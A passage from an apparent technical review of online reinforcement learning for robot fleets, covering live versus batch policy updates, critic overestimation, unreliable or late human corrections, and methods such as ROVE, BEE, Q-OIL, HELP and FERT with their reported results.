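**From recordings to live robots.** The team first finetuned π0.5 on 337 hours of demonstrations. They then trained the policy and critic on 652 hours of recordings, which added old rollouts, both good and bad, and 188 hours of people deliberately exploring failures. After that, they started the robots. Three robots worked on each long task and four on the shop tasks, for four hours in total, or about 60 robot-hours. Half of each training batch came from the old recordings and half from the new ones. To save time, the learner now updated only the action-generating part of the policy. It sent out new weights every 50 training steps. In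 a separate eight-hour run, an episode typically took 41 seconds to reach the learner, and new weights took 38 seconds to reach a robot.

The team also changed the target for live training. In the first stage, the target for long tasks looked ten chunks ahead, so that the value of a success spread back ten seconds at a time. During live training, they found such long targets less effective and went back to one chunk. They think takeovers are the likely reason. Suppose the robot knocks over a teacup and an operator picks it up four seconds later. A ten-second target gives the robot's mistake the value of the table after the rescue, while a one-second target uses the critic's estimate for a table with a fallen cup. The shorter target doesn't completely remove the operator's influence, because the quantile still includes what operators did in such situations. Yang and colleagues' target, which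 samples from the current policy, is stricter in this respect.

**Results.** The shop figures below are average success rates. For the long tasks, evaluators gave each step 1 point if the robot did it unaided, 0.5 if the robot did it with a slight flaw or needed one retry, and 0 if the robot failed.

| Training | Shop tasks | Tea | Juice | Cocktail | Shoes | Long-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
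| SFT on demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Learning While Deploying, before live training | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Learning While Deploying, after live training | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Long-task scores give partial credit, so a robot that does five of six steps perfectly and then fails to serve the tea scores 0.83. A score of 0.91 therefore does not mean that 91% of attempts succeeded. Every method except SFT nearly solved the shop tasks, so those tasks are of little use for judging which method is best.

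The rise from 0.79 to 0.91 is the best evidence for live training, since the same policy and critic continued with new data. The comparison with the other methods is less controlled because they trained on different data. RECAP had twice as much new data, in two rounds of about 60 robot-hours, but neither it nor HG-DAgger trained on the 316 hours of old rollouts and explored failures. Results were also better with the quantile critic. With a conventional critic that predicts a single number, the long-task score rose only from 0.72 to 0.78 with live training.

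### Batches or continuous updates?

It is unclear how much the schedule itself matters, because none of these studies ran the same method on the same amount of data under both schedules. Learning While Deploying differs from RECAP in its critic, policy update and data as well as its timing. ALOE beat RECAP by 25 percentage points on phone assembly when both worked in rounds, which suggests that a better critic can help a great deal without continuous updates.

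There are still good reasons to update continuously. During a batch of 300 rollouts, an operator may correct the same bad grasp a hundred times before the policy learns from any of the corrections. If the policy updates during the rollouts, the fault may disappear after a few corrections, and the operator can move on to the next fault. Skills that depend on contact also benefit from many small experiments, each building on the last, as with the Ethernet plug.

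Batch updates are easier to control than live ones because engineers can test each new version before it runs on a robot, keep the old one, and restart from the pretrained weights each time, as RECAP does. In a live fleet, a bad update can reach every robot in about a minute, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no explicit safety safeguards. *EXPO-FT* allows updates after every step, every episode or every batch of episodes. Updating after every step needs the least data, but the other options may suit safety requirements better.

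I would update continuously when the difficult part of a task is short, failures have minor consequences and the robot can try again hundreds of times a day. Freezing the VLA, as Xu and colleagues do, also limits the harm a bad update can cause. For a policy that many robots share, or a task where mistakes have serious consequences, updating in batches is the safer default. Long tasks can benefit from continuous updates too, but the only strong example began with 16 robots and 652 hours of recordings.

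### How instability shows itself

The most common fault is a critic whose scores are too high. The policy is trained to choose actions with high scores, so it learns to repeat the actions that the critic overrates. Luo and colleagues warn that this happens when operators keep making long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training. If a robot misaligns a plug and a person always finishes the job 20 steps later, the critic gives the misaligned position a value near $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. The robot never fails from that position, so the buffer has no data that would lower the estimate. Luo and colleagues advise operators to make short, specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

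*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) changes the critic's training instead. The critic learns to score the robot's last actions before each takeover (up to ten, or one second) lower on average than the action a model of successful human behaviour would choose. Operators can also mark a state as unrecoverable, which gives it the value of a certain failure. Small policies trained this way reached 90% success on five tasks within 18 to 63 minutes. The team hasn't shown that the method works with a VLA.

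Engineers can check for inflated scores while training runs. If success earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns any, no true value can exceed 1. The average score at the start of a rollout should also be close to the robot's actual success rate, or a little lower because of the discount. If scores climb while the success rate stays flat, they may be inflated. Yang and colleagues compared the critic's scores with the results of new rollouts by the current policy and found a correlation of 0.96, versus 0.76 for the value function that their AWR and RECAP baselines used.

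A policy can also drift away from movements that make sense. In Xu and colleagues' tests on the Ethernet task, removing the penalty that keeps the actor near the VLA's chunk hurt performance more than any other change. When they kept the penalty but stopped giving the actor the VLA's chunk as an input, the actor wandered early in training and sometimes behaved senselessly. It eventually matched the full method, but only after many more failures, which can break parts on a real robot. The distance between the actor's chunk and the VLA's is easy to log, and a sudden increase is a reason to pause.

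A dip in the success rate is harder to interpret. RECAP and AWR each lost five percentage points between the first and second rounds of phone assembly, then gained at least 20 in the third. A five-point change could easily be luck, so engineers who roll back after every dip would discard good updates. A fall that persists over several checks, or a rise in human takeovers after a long decline, is a better reason to stop the learner and return to earlier weights. Engineers may also need to restore an earlier critic, because the restored policy will soon repeat the same mistakes if it learns from the same faulty scores.

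## Detecting and handling unreliable human input

Restoring earlier weights doesn't fix a problem caused by bad human data, because the next round of training on that data will bring the problem back. HG-DAgger trains the robot to imitate every correction, and RECAP labels every correction as good, so both depend on people correcting the robot well.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, measured how well people correct a robot. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The team also trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its critic to estimate how many steps remained until success after each action. After an action in a correction, the robot was on average 3.16 times as far from success as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times in full demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended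 up further from success than when the person stepped in. People still helped overall, since their action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the person. The critic's estimates are imperfect, though, and may underrate good solutions that differ from the reference policy's.

Different faults leave different traces in the recordings:

| Fault | Visible sign | What to try |
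|---|---|---|
| Awkward controls | The robot jerks at the handover, or the operator needs far more steps than a practised colleague | More practice, or controls that preserve the robot's grip |
| Hesitation after a takeover | The arm pauses or pulls back, and later the policy does the same by itself | Mark off the first moments and don't treat them as good actions |
| Late reaction | The robot is stuck or going wrong for several seconds before each takeover | Ask operators how late they were, and record the answer |
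| Operators with different styles | Actions in the same situation fall into separate groups | Agree on one way to do the task, or follow people only where they agree |
| Inconsistent judges | The same pair of rollouts gets a different answer the second time | Use several judges, and include pairs with a known answer |
| A wrong picture of what the robot has learned | The teacher repeats what the robot can already do, or exaggerates movements | Show the teacher a test rollout after each update |

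### Awkward controls

To avoid a jump when a person takes over a robot hand, Zhu and colleagues first match the operator's pose to the robot's. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) instead starts from the robot's current grasp and applies only the fingertip movements the operator makes after the takeover. If the robot is holding a cup and the operator's hand is open at the takeover, the robot keeps holding the cup. For small corrections, the operator can also leave the policy running and add brief wrist movements to its arm commands.

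Better controls can prevent the jump at the handover. The operator still needs a moment to work out what the robot was doing and what to do next, and the computer records that moment too.

### ROVE: setting aside the operator's first moments

*ROVE* (2026), by XPENG Robotics and three universities, studied this problem on a humanoid with dexterous hands. The robot had to erase marks from a whiteboard and put a slice of bread into a toaster. When a supervisor expected a problem, they paused the policy. An operator in motion-capture gear and a headset matched the robot's pose as closely as possible and then took control of its whole body. Even skilled operators often hesitated, pulled the hand back or kept pushing from a bad position.

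HG-DAgger copied all of this. On both tasks it did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated too.

ROVE divides each takeover into an adaptation period, while the operator is finding their bearings, and a recovery, which begins once they are clearly making progress. The reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful episode} \\ -500 & \text{at the end of a failed autonomous rollout} \\ -500 & \text{at } t_r \text{, the end of the adaptation period} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

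The position of the third penalty determines whether hesitation looks good or bad. Suppose an operator takes over at step 200, hesitates until step 260 and finishes the task at step 400. With the penalty at step 260, the return from step 230 is −669, so the hesitation looks nearly as bad as a failure. If the penalty is at step 200 instead, the return is −170 and the hesitation looks like the beginning of a success.

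ROVE also changes how the value function learns. Clumsy corrections drag down the average result that an ordinary value function predicts. ROVE first calculates a target from the next 16 steps,

$$\hat V_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+15} r_i + V(o_{t+16}),$$

and then penalises errors unequally:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[w\,\big(\hat V_t - V(o_t)\big)^2\right], \qquad w = \begin{cases} 0.7 & \text{if } \hat V_t \ge V(o_t) \\ 0.3 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

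The loss penalizes underestimating a good result more than overestimating a bad one, so the prediction moves towards the better results in the data. Suppose that half the recorded attempts from a situation have a target of −0.2 and half −0.8, after scaling to lie between −1 and 0. An ordinary value function would predict the average, −0.5, while ROVE's would predict −0.38. A mediocre correction worth −0.45 would therefore count as better than expected under the ordinary value function but worse than expected under ROVE's.

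The policy then trains on positive and negative labels as in RECAP, except that a correction gets a positive label only if its advantage is in the top 30%. The value function scores images and needs no robot actions, so the team could also train it on videos of people doing the tasks, 180 per task, half of them failures.

Each task started with about 220 demonstrations, and each of three rounds added 69 to 104 episodes. ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard (20 trials) and from 57% to 87% with the toaster (30 trials). Its average success rate was higher than those of HG-DAgger, filtered copying and a version of RECAP trained on the same robot data. That version used a different value function and, unlike ROVE, labelled all recoveries as positive, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

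There is only limited evidence that the position of the penalty matters. Moving it to the start of the takeover gave 50% success on the whiteboard, 30 points below the full method, but that test also used a longer look-ahead of 50 steps. With the same look-ahead and the penalty in its usual place, success was 65%. The change in position therefore accounts for 15 points, or three trials out of 20, which could be luck. Still, marking the end of adaptation slightly late is safer than marking it early, because a late mark loses only a little of the recovery, while an early one keeps some of the hesitation.

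### Stepping in too late or too soon

People seldom take over at the first bad movement. In the recordings from Teegavarapu and colleagues, the robot's actions just before a takeover were hardly worse than at other times, but its progress had stalled or reversed. A model based on recent progress identified 61% of the moments when people were in control, compared with 45% for a model based on bad actions. But only 18% of the moments picked by the progress model were real interventions, and 11% of those picked by the action model.

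A late correction shows the policy how to recover from a bad situation but not how to avoid it. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, tested the effect with HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid, using a computer as the expert and the same amount of expert data each time. The average reward was 4,165 when the expert reacted quickly, 3,714 with a medium delay and 3,343 with a long one. People supervising simulated cars intervened late without being told to, sometimes because they didn't react in time and sometimes because they waited to see whether the car would recover.

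To correct for this, the team asks operators afterwards how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). These ratings make takeovers comparable. If a patient operator stepped in, the preceding seconds were probably worse than any that an equally or less patient operator let pass. A cost model learns from these comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula, and the policy learns to avoid actions with a high predicted cost. On a simulated motorway, 34% of drives ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. At a busy intersection, crashes were somewhat rarer, but the completion rate didn't improve.

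Inexperienced operators may instead intervene too early. In Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and could guide it once per tunnel. Novices stepped in earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot time to solve the problem itself. The statistical test seems to treat the 108 tunnel runs as independent, although each person contributed four, so the difference is less certain than the reported significance suggests.

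Neither habit is always wrong. As ProgressFlip's pouring task showed, early takeovers prevent damage but give some methods less to learn from. Engineers should therefore tell operators when to step in, based on the training method.

### Operators who differ

Much of the apparent noise in human input reflects differences in skill or style. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) had a skilled and an unskilled operator train a robot to push a T-shaped block into place. The skilled operator needed 99 steps per successful attempt and the unskilled one needed 125. After an hour, HG-DAgger's average success rate was 63%, but the lower end of its confidence range was 40%. Their own method, SiLRI, stayed near 74%. Each operator did only one training run, so other causes could explain part of the difference.

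A single operator can be inconsistent too. In 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot on a hook, people's movements were similar while they picked up the knot but varied a lot near the hook. HG-DAgger's success on this task fell to 40% as more poor corrections came in, while SiLRI reached a steady 100%.

SiLRI learns how much people's actions vary in each situation. It keeps the policy close to the average human action where those actions vary little, and gives the policy more freedom to follow the critic where they vary a lot.

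### BEE: following people only where they agree

People may be consistent in one part of a movement but not another. For example, they might always lower a plug to the same height but twist it differently each time. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies SiLRI's idea separately to every number in the action chunk.

BEE keeps a finetuned π0.5 frozen and trains a small network to adjust its chunks, much as RL Token does. It also trains a correction model on the operators' takeovers. Given the VLA's proposed chunk $\tilde A$, this model predicts the average human change $\mu_i$ to each number $i$ and the spread $\sigma_i$ of those changes. The predicted human chunk is $\hat A = \tilde A + \mu$. For a chunk of $D$ numbers, BEE measures how far the policy's chunk $A$ is from it as

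$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{(A_i - \hat A_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

and tries to keep $\rho$ below a limit, which was 0.3 for the phone-charging task.

For example, a chunk might have two numbers, with spreads of 0.1 and 0.3. If the policy differs from the predicted human action by 0.1 on the first number, where people agree more, $\rho$ is 0.5, which exceeds the limit. The same difference on the second number gives a $\rho$ of only 0.06.

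The policy's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{-Q(x, A) + \eta\,\|A - \tilde A\|^2 + \lambda(x)\,\rho}{1 + \lambda(x)}.$$

The first two terms are the same as in RL Token. The weight $\lambda$ depends on the situation $x$, growing where the policy breaks the limit and shrinking towards zero where the policy stays within it.

The team tested BEE on plugging in a phone charger, hanging a snack packet on a rack, aligning a cloth with a frame, and placing a bowl in simulation. Each method had a total of 90 episodes per real task and 45 for the bowl. The success rates, in percent, come from three rounds of 20 trials:

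| Task | Finetuned π0.5 | DSRL | RL Token | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charger | 90.0 | 93.3 | 58.3 | 100.0 |
| Snack packet | 0.0 | 13.3 | 21.7 | 85.0 |
| Cloth | 36.7 | 31.7 | 73.3 | 90.0 |
| Bowl (simulated) | 28.3 | 30.0 | 76.7 | 90.0 |
| Average | 38.8 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 91.2 |

On average, people controlled the robot for 30.5% of the training steps with BEE and 49.0% with RL Token. The team's own version of RL Token reached 96.7% success on the phone charger with about three times as much data. DAgger, which copied the operators' corrections, again made a good policy worse, lowering success on the phone charger from 90.0% to 63.3%.

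The recordings support the basic idea. On the phone charger, the spread of human corrections was about three times as large for the most variable arm joint as for the most consistent one. Replacing the separate limits with a single limit per situation, as in SiLRI, did not change the results on the phone charger but sharply reduced success with the snack packet.

BEE measures whether people agree, so it cannot detect a mistake they all make. If every operator grips the packet badly in the same way, BEE will hold the policy to that grip. Two operators with different but equally good styles are also a problem, because the predicted human action lies between them and may suit neither. The large spread then loosens the limit, but the team has not yet tested BEE with several operators.

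### Treating a correction as a hint

Q-OIL makes a weaker assumption, that a correction usually points to a region worth exploring. It gives the robot a small bonus $b$ for each step under human control, but keeps this bonus out of the long-term predictions. It does so by training two critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward, and the policy follows an optimistic critic with the target

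$$y = r + b\,m + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(o', a'),$$

where $m$ is 1 if a person supplied the action and 0 otherwise.

With a single critic, the bonuses would spread back to the mistake that caused the takeover. If $b$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the takeover lasts 20 steps, the mistake would gain about 1.8 in value, more than the reward of 1 for finishing the task, so the robot would learn to provoke takeovers. With two critics, each human action gains only its own 0.1, and the mistake gains nothing.

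Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this with a frozen VLA and a small network that corrects its actions. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts, while a method that used corrections without the bonus never succeeded. On a pouring task, the success rates were 70% and 30%, with only ten attempts each. In simulation, HG-DAgger was competitive when the simulated operator was perfect, but fell behind as the operator got worse. Experiments with flawless simulated experts can therefore overstate how well methods that copy corrections work.

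### Judges who make mistakes

Judges can be unreliable without ever touching the controls. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, a judge picked the better of two rollouts 73% of the time. If three such judges vote and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.73^3 + 3 \times 0.73^2 \times 0.27 \approx 0.82.$$

Five judges would be right 87% of the time.

Adding judges does not correct an error that all of them make. Suppose that in 20% of the pairs the camera hides a loose lid, so every judge picks the wrong rollout. If each judge is still right 73% of the time overall, a majority of three is right only 78% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise that above 80%. The blind spot also makes judges agree more often without making them more accurate. Two of these judges would agree on 87% of pairs, compared with 61% if their errors were independent. Engineers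 should therefore include some pairs with a known answer, such as a rollout that someone has checked by hand, and show a few pairs twice to measure consistency.

Robotics has little data of this kind. Zhu, Meger and Dudek observe that most research on learning robot behaviour from preferences replaces human judges with a formula, which always gives consistent answers. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark of robot failures, uses human judgement to mark when each failure happened and what kind it was. But one person made all 756 records, so they can't be used to measure how often two people would agree.

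### What teachers think the robot has learned

Even a careful teacher can give the wrong lesson if they misjudge what the robot knows. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) studied this by having 34 people teach a car in a simulated racing game. Of these, 29 had little or no experience of developing AI. Half of the participants taught only by demonstration, while the others could also write instructions, such as to stay in the middle of the road, which a language model used to design the policy.

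Both groups stopped when their cars drove about equally well on the practice track. The group with instructions had used 44% less demonstration data, and its cars were faster on new tracks. The teachers didn't foresee this advantage; the two groups had similar expectations of how their cars would do on new tracks. A driving game is much simpler than a robot arm, whose controls add to the difficulty. The same paper cites research in which an unfamiliar remote control made untrained people four to seven times slower at a daily task.

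Teachers mostly infer what a robot has learned from how it behaves. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot learned nothing, but its scripted glances and movements convinced teachers that it was learning, and the teachers exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing for no benefit. When a robot learned only after the session, teachers couldn't see what it still lacked and tended to give similar, overly safe demonstrations. The reviewed studies all came from a single reference list, so they may not be representative.

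Training in batches makes this problem more likely, because operators see no change until the next update. Engineers can at least tell operators when the policy last changed and which faults already have enough corrections.

### Carelessness and sabotage

Zhu, Oh and Simmons cite methods that detect when a teacher stops paying attention or gives incorrect feedback. Deliberate sabotage is harder to handle with the methods above, which were designed for honest mistakes. BEE, for example, would rate a saboteur as reliable if they always pushed the arm in the same wrong direction, and a majority vote fails once most of the judges are dishonest. PreferenceFlow's test with randomly reversed labels shows that bad input can make a robot perform worse than it would with no input.

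A simple precaution is to store the operator's identity with every takeover and label. If one person's data turns out to be bad, engineers can remove it and retrain from weights saved before the model was trained on it.

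## Measuring and reducing the human effort

Extra judges, repeated questions and better-trained operators all make human input more reliable, but they also take more of people's time. Papers on robot learning seldom report how much. Most report "data efficiency" instead, a term that blurs four separate costs:

- Robot-hours are the time that robots spend running, added up over all the robots.
- Control time is the time a person spends driving a robot, in takeovers or demonstrations.
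- Attention is the time a person has to watch, whether or not they touch the controls.
- Resets and labels are the work between rollouts, such as putting objects back and recording the outcome.

A method can lower one cost and raise another, as ThriftyDAgger did by calling for fewer but longer takeovers.

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better measure, the gain in success rate and throughput per unit of human labour and time. But it doesn't report the hours, so readers can't calculate the measure from the paper. Other papers' reporting is also incomplete. The table shows the effort four systems required on a single task, excluding the work that went into each starting policy.

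| System and task | Robot time | Control time | Attention | Resets and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP: box assembly, one round | Up to 160 robot-hours | Not given | Up to 60 hours for the rollouts with corrections | 960 of each |
| Tang and colleagues: one insertion task | 50 episodes | About 2 to 4 minutes | 50 episodes | Up to 50 resets, no outcome labels |
| Zhai and colleagues: beaker into refrigerator, two rounds | Not given | 443 recoveries, length not given | Two people for twelve robots, hours not given | Not given |
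| *Learning from Fleet Experience*: phone packaging, final stage | 660 robot-hours | None | Safety monitoring, number of people not given | 9,834 labels and about as many resets |

The RECAP figures are upper limits that assume every rollout ran to the 600-second time limit. The 960 rollouts would then take 160 hours, including 60 hours for the 360 with corrections.

The time a person spends controlling the robot can be a small part of the total human time. Someone had to watch all 50 episodes to supply PreferenceFlow's few minutes of corrections, which would take 50 minutes if each episode lasts a minute. For RECAP's boxes, 960 resets would add 16 hours to the watching time if each reset takes a minute.

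An hour of one kind of work also isn't equivalent to an hour of another, because some work takes more skill. Resetting a scene doesn't take the skill that teleoperating a robot does. Zhai and colleagues say that becoming a skilled teleoperator often takes weeks or months of training. In their test-tube task, the operator has to lift the tube high enough to clear the rack and slow down for the insertion, and do both the same way every time.

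### HELP: two people and twelve robots

HELP, which Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2026, splits the work between a floor operator and a teleoperator, so neither has to switch between the two jobs. The floor operator walks among twelve robots, resets their scenes and presses a key on a portable keyboard when one of them is about to fail. The teleoperator stays in one place, sees that robot's camera images in a virtual-reality headset and controls the robot remotely until it recovers.

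The floor operator sees the policy fail many times a day, so they learn its weak points and can arrange the objects to provoke the same failures again. Their key presses are also used to train a two-billion-parameter model to signal automatically when a human should take over, with ordinary moments from rollouts as negative examples. If the headset's commands drop out briefly, the current policy controls the robot, but the robot holds still if the outage lasts too long.

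Two people for twelve robots comes to ten minutes of human time per robot-hour, compared with 60 when every robot has its own operator. But this assumes that the robots keep running. One teleoperator can drive only one robot at a time, so a queue builds up if the robots need control for more than a twelfth of the time. Resets are probably a tighter limit. If each takes 20 seconds, one person can reset all twelve robots only once every four minutes. An attempt at the refrigerator task takes about 80 seconds, so the robots would stand idle for two thirds of the time. Zhai and colleagues don't report how long their robots waited.

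### Cutting a rollout into useful and harmful parts

A policy that has trained on many recoveries starts to succeed by trial and error. For example, it knocks a beaker, backs off and tries again. Training the policy to imitate these successful rollouts in full would make it slower.

HELP therefore cuts up the robots' own rollouts with a vision-language model called VLAC-CUT. The model estimates progress on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 is the starting state and a negative number means that the robot has made things worse than at the start. It then sorts the rollout into four kinds of segment:

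- Progress and recovery segments go into the training data.
- Idle segments and segments that lead to failure do not.

Suppose progress rises to 40 as the robot lifts the beaker, falls to 10 when the beaker slips, and returns to 40 when the robot regrasps it. The policy trains on the first lift and the regrasp, but not on the slip. RECAP would keep the slip and label it negative. Zhai and colleagues discard harmful segments because they found no reliable way for a flow policy to learn from them.

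The comparison below doesn't count the human work that went into building VLAC-CUT. Annotators marked 331,762 points of progress in the training videos and described what was happening at each. Even at ten seconds per point, this would take over 900 hours. People also staged failures for the in-house recordings, because public datasets contain mostly successes. Training then took 16 days on 144 graphics processors. A team that reuses the finished model can spread this labor and computation over many tasks.

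VLAC-CUT finds setbacks better than the other models tested, but far from perfectly. Zhai and colleagues measured how well each model ranked real setbacks above other moments in held-out videos, where 100% is a perfect ranking. VLAC-CUT scored 39.5%, the next best model 22.0% and Robometer 11.5%. The test videos come from the same collections as VLAC-CUT's training videos, which gives it an advantage.

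### What HELP gains from the same human corrections

Zhai and colleagues tested HELP by finetuning π0.5 on four laboratory tasks: putting a beaker in a refrigerator, loading a microplate reader, moving four test tubes to another rack, and preparing a beaker on a magnetic stirrer. In each round they trained two policies from the same starting point with the same number of human recoveries. One learned from the recoveries and the original demonstrations, while the other, HELP, also learned from the robots' own segments.

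| Task and round | Human recoveries | Success at the start | With corrections only | With HELP | Throughput: start / corrections / HELP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator, 1 | 201 | 20% | 35% | 45% | 10 / 14 / 19 |
| Refrigerator, 2 | 242 | 45% | 60% | 80% | 19 / 33 / 42 |
| Microplate, 1 | 168 | 30% | 40% | 45% | 13 / 16 / 18 |
| Microplate, 2 | 134 | 45% | 60% | 90% | 18 / 25 / 42 |
| Test tubes, 1 | 352 | 35% | 45% | 55% | 14 / 19 / 20 |
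| Test tubes, 2 | 300 | 55% | 70% | 95% | 20 / 28 / 37 |
| Stirrer, 1 | 230 | 55% | 70% | 90% | 66 / 83 / 112 |

The final policies succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts, and throughput was 1.7 to 4.2 times that of the base policy. To measure how much more HELP gets from the same corrections, the team divided the two gains:

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{gain with HELP}}{\text{gain with corrections only}}.$$

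In the second microplate round, HELP gained 45 percentage points and corrections alone gained 15, an amplification of 3. Across the seven comparisons, amplification averaged 2.21 for success (ranging from 1.5 to 3.0) and 2.15 for throughput (ranging from 1.2 to 3.4).

Zhai and colleagues don't say how many trials they ran for each success rate. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 trials. If so, the first refrigerator round compares nine successes with seven, and the ratio between them means little. Across all seven comparisons, HELP would have succeeded in 100 of 140 trials and corrections alone in 76, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Both policies in the second round started from HELP's first-round model, so the table doesn't show how well two rounds of corrections alone would work.

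It is less clear whether the cutting caused the gain, because the team didn't train a policy on whole successful rollouts for comparison. The gain may come partly from having more data of any kind. The team also didn't test other ways of dividing the labour, since every experiment used the same two roles.

The throughput figures also appear to leave out resets, since they match the success rate multiplied by the number of average-length attempts that fit into an hour. Most of the improvement comes from fewer failures, not faster work. In the test-tube task, an attempt took 93 seconds before training, 105 after the first round and 93 after the second. The team attributes this to the policy first learning to recover from mistakes, which takes time, and then learning to avoid them.

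### Adding robots to HG-DAgger

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), researchers from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI used up to 96 two-armed robots and stopped collecting human actions partway through training.

The study trained a separate version of π0 for each of five tasks: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone charger, assembling a stool, and packing a phone with its accessories. It tested every policy on two robots that had collected no training data, with 60 trials on each.

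Finetuning on demonstrations gave an average success rate of 36.3%. HG-DAgger, with people correcting several robots at once, raised it to 81.0%. The robots then practised without takeovers, in a stage described below, and reached 97.3%. The table shows success rates (%) on the three hardest tasks for different numbers of robots. Time per robot was the same within each row, so larger fleets also collected more data.

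| Task and method | Start | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charger, HG-DAgger | 15.8 | 0.8 | – | 59.2 | 59.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Phone charger, own successes | 60.0 | – | 40.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | – | – | – |
| Stool, HG-DAgger | 63.3 | 1.7 | – | 80.0 | 80.0 | 63.3 | – | – | – |
| Stool, own successes | 81.7 | – | – | – | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | – | – |
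| Phone packaging, HG-DAgger | 1.7 | 1.7 | – | 32.5 | 65.0 | 67.5 | – | – | – |
| Phone packaging, own successes | 79.2 | – | – | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

Corrections collected on a single robot ruined the stool and charger policies. The team suspects that these policies overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Using four to eight robots fixed the problem, but HG-DAgger then levelled off on the charger and phone packaging tasks and got worse on the stool task. On the flower and T-shirt tasks, it was still improving at eight robots, the largest fleet tried.

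The team suggests that people may not have been able to watch and correct so many robots well, but it didn't test this explanation or report the number of operators. More corrections could still help, at least on phone packaging, where success rose from 67.5% to 79.2% when the team pooled the corrections from all its fleet sizes. The policies trained on the pooled corrections are the starting points for the second row of each task and count towards the 81.0% average.

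### How failures select which successes to rehearse

In the final stage, the robots work without takeovers. People only reset the scenes, watch for danger and mark each rollout as a success or a failure. The policy copies successful rollouts, but it doesn't copy all parts of them equally often. The method, called FERT, uses failures to find the parts that need more practice:

1. When a rollout fails, the software takes a clip of up to three seconds that ends a third of a second before the recording does.
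2. It describes each frame of the clip by its image features and the positions of the robot's joints.
3. It slides the clip along every stored success, from any robot, and finds the stretch that matches best. The match can run at up to twice the clip's speed, because robots do the same step at different speeds.
4. It picks the ten closest stretches and adds one second at each end.
5. It raises the chance that the policy will train on the action chunks inside them.

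For example, if a robot misses the socket with a charger, the policy is trained more on rollouts in which other robots plugged the charger in from the same position. No one has to say what went wrong, and the method needs no critic.

Each chunk has a weight $w$, and the chance of training on it is proportional to that weight. After every failure, the software updates the weights:

$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.88\,w_{\text{old}} + \text{overlap},$$

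where the overlap is the share of the chunk that lies inside a chosen stretch. New chunks start at 0.5. After one failure, a chunk fully inside a stretch has a weight of 1.44 and a chunk outside has 0.44, so the policy trains on the first about three times as often. If the next failure happens at the same step, the weights become 2.27 and 0.39, a ratio of almost six. The factor of 0.88 lets old failures fade once the policy stops making them.

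The team gives a simple argument for why this should help. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and the robot fails a given step with probability $\varphi$. In their model, the benefit of practising one successful chunk from that step is proportional to $\varphi^2$. One factor of $\varphi$ arises because the policy has more left to learn on a step it often fails, and the other because fixing that step improves the whole task more. Practice on a step that fails 30% of the time is then worth nine times as much as practice on one that fails 10% of the time. The argument assumes that the search finds the right step.

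The experiments support the idea. With 16 robots on phone packaging, the full method reached a success rate of 86.7%. When the policy trained on all successes equally, its success rate fell from 79.2% to 64.2%. Without the extra second at each end of a stretch, the method reached 57.5%. It is also sensitive to its settings. Lowering the factor of 0.88 to 0.8 cut success to 70.8%, and sending the robots new weights every 100 training steps instead of every 500 cut it to 75.0%. Each figure seems to come from one training run, so some of these differences may reflect variation between runs.

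### Why small fleets could get worse

With two robots, learning from their own successes lowered the charger policy from 60.0% to 40.0%. With four, it lowered the phone-packaging policy from 79.2% to 50.8%. The smaller drops with eight robots could be due to chance.

According to the team, a small fleet collects too few successes to cover the different ways the policy fails. The search always returns the ten closest stretches, so when none of them shows the same problem, the policy gets extra practice on something irrelevant.

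Forgetting probably makes this worse. The demonstrations and corrections from earlier stages aren't used in the final stage, so a policy in a four-robot fleet trains only on what those four robots did. The test without the search shows that a policy trained to copy its own successes can lose earlier learning even with 16 robots. Keeping some of the human data in the mixture might prevent this, but the team didn't try it. They also didn't run a small fleet for longer, which would show whether the number of robots matters or only the amount of data.

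### What the 96-robot result cost, and whom it beat

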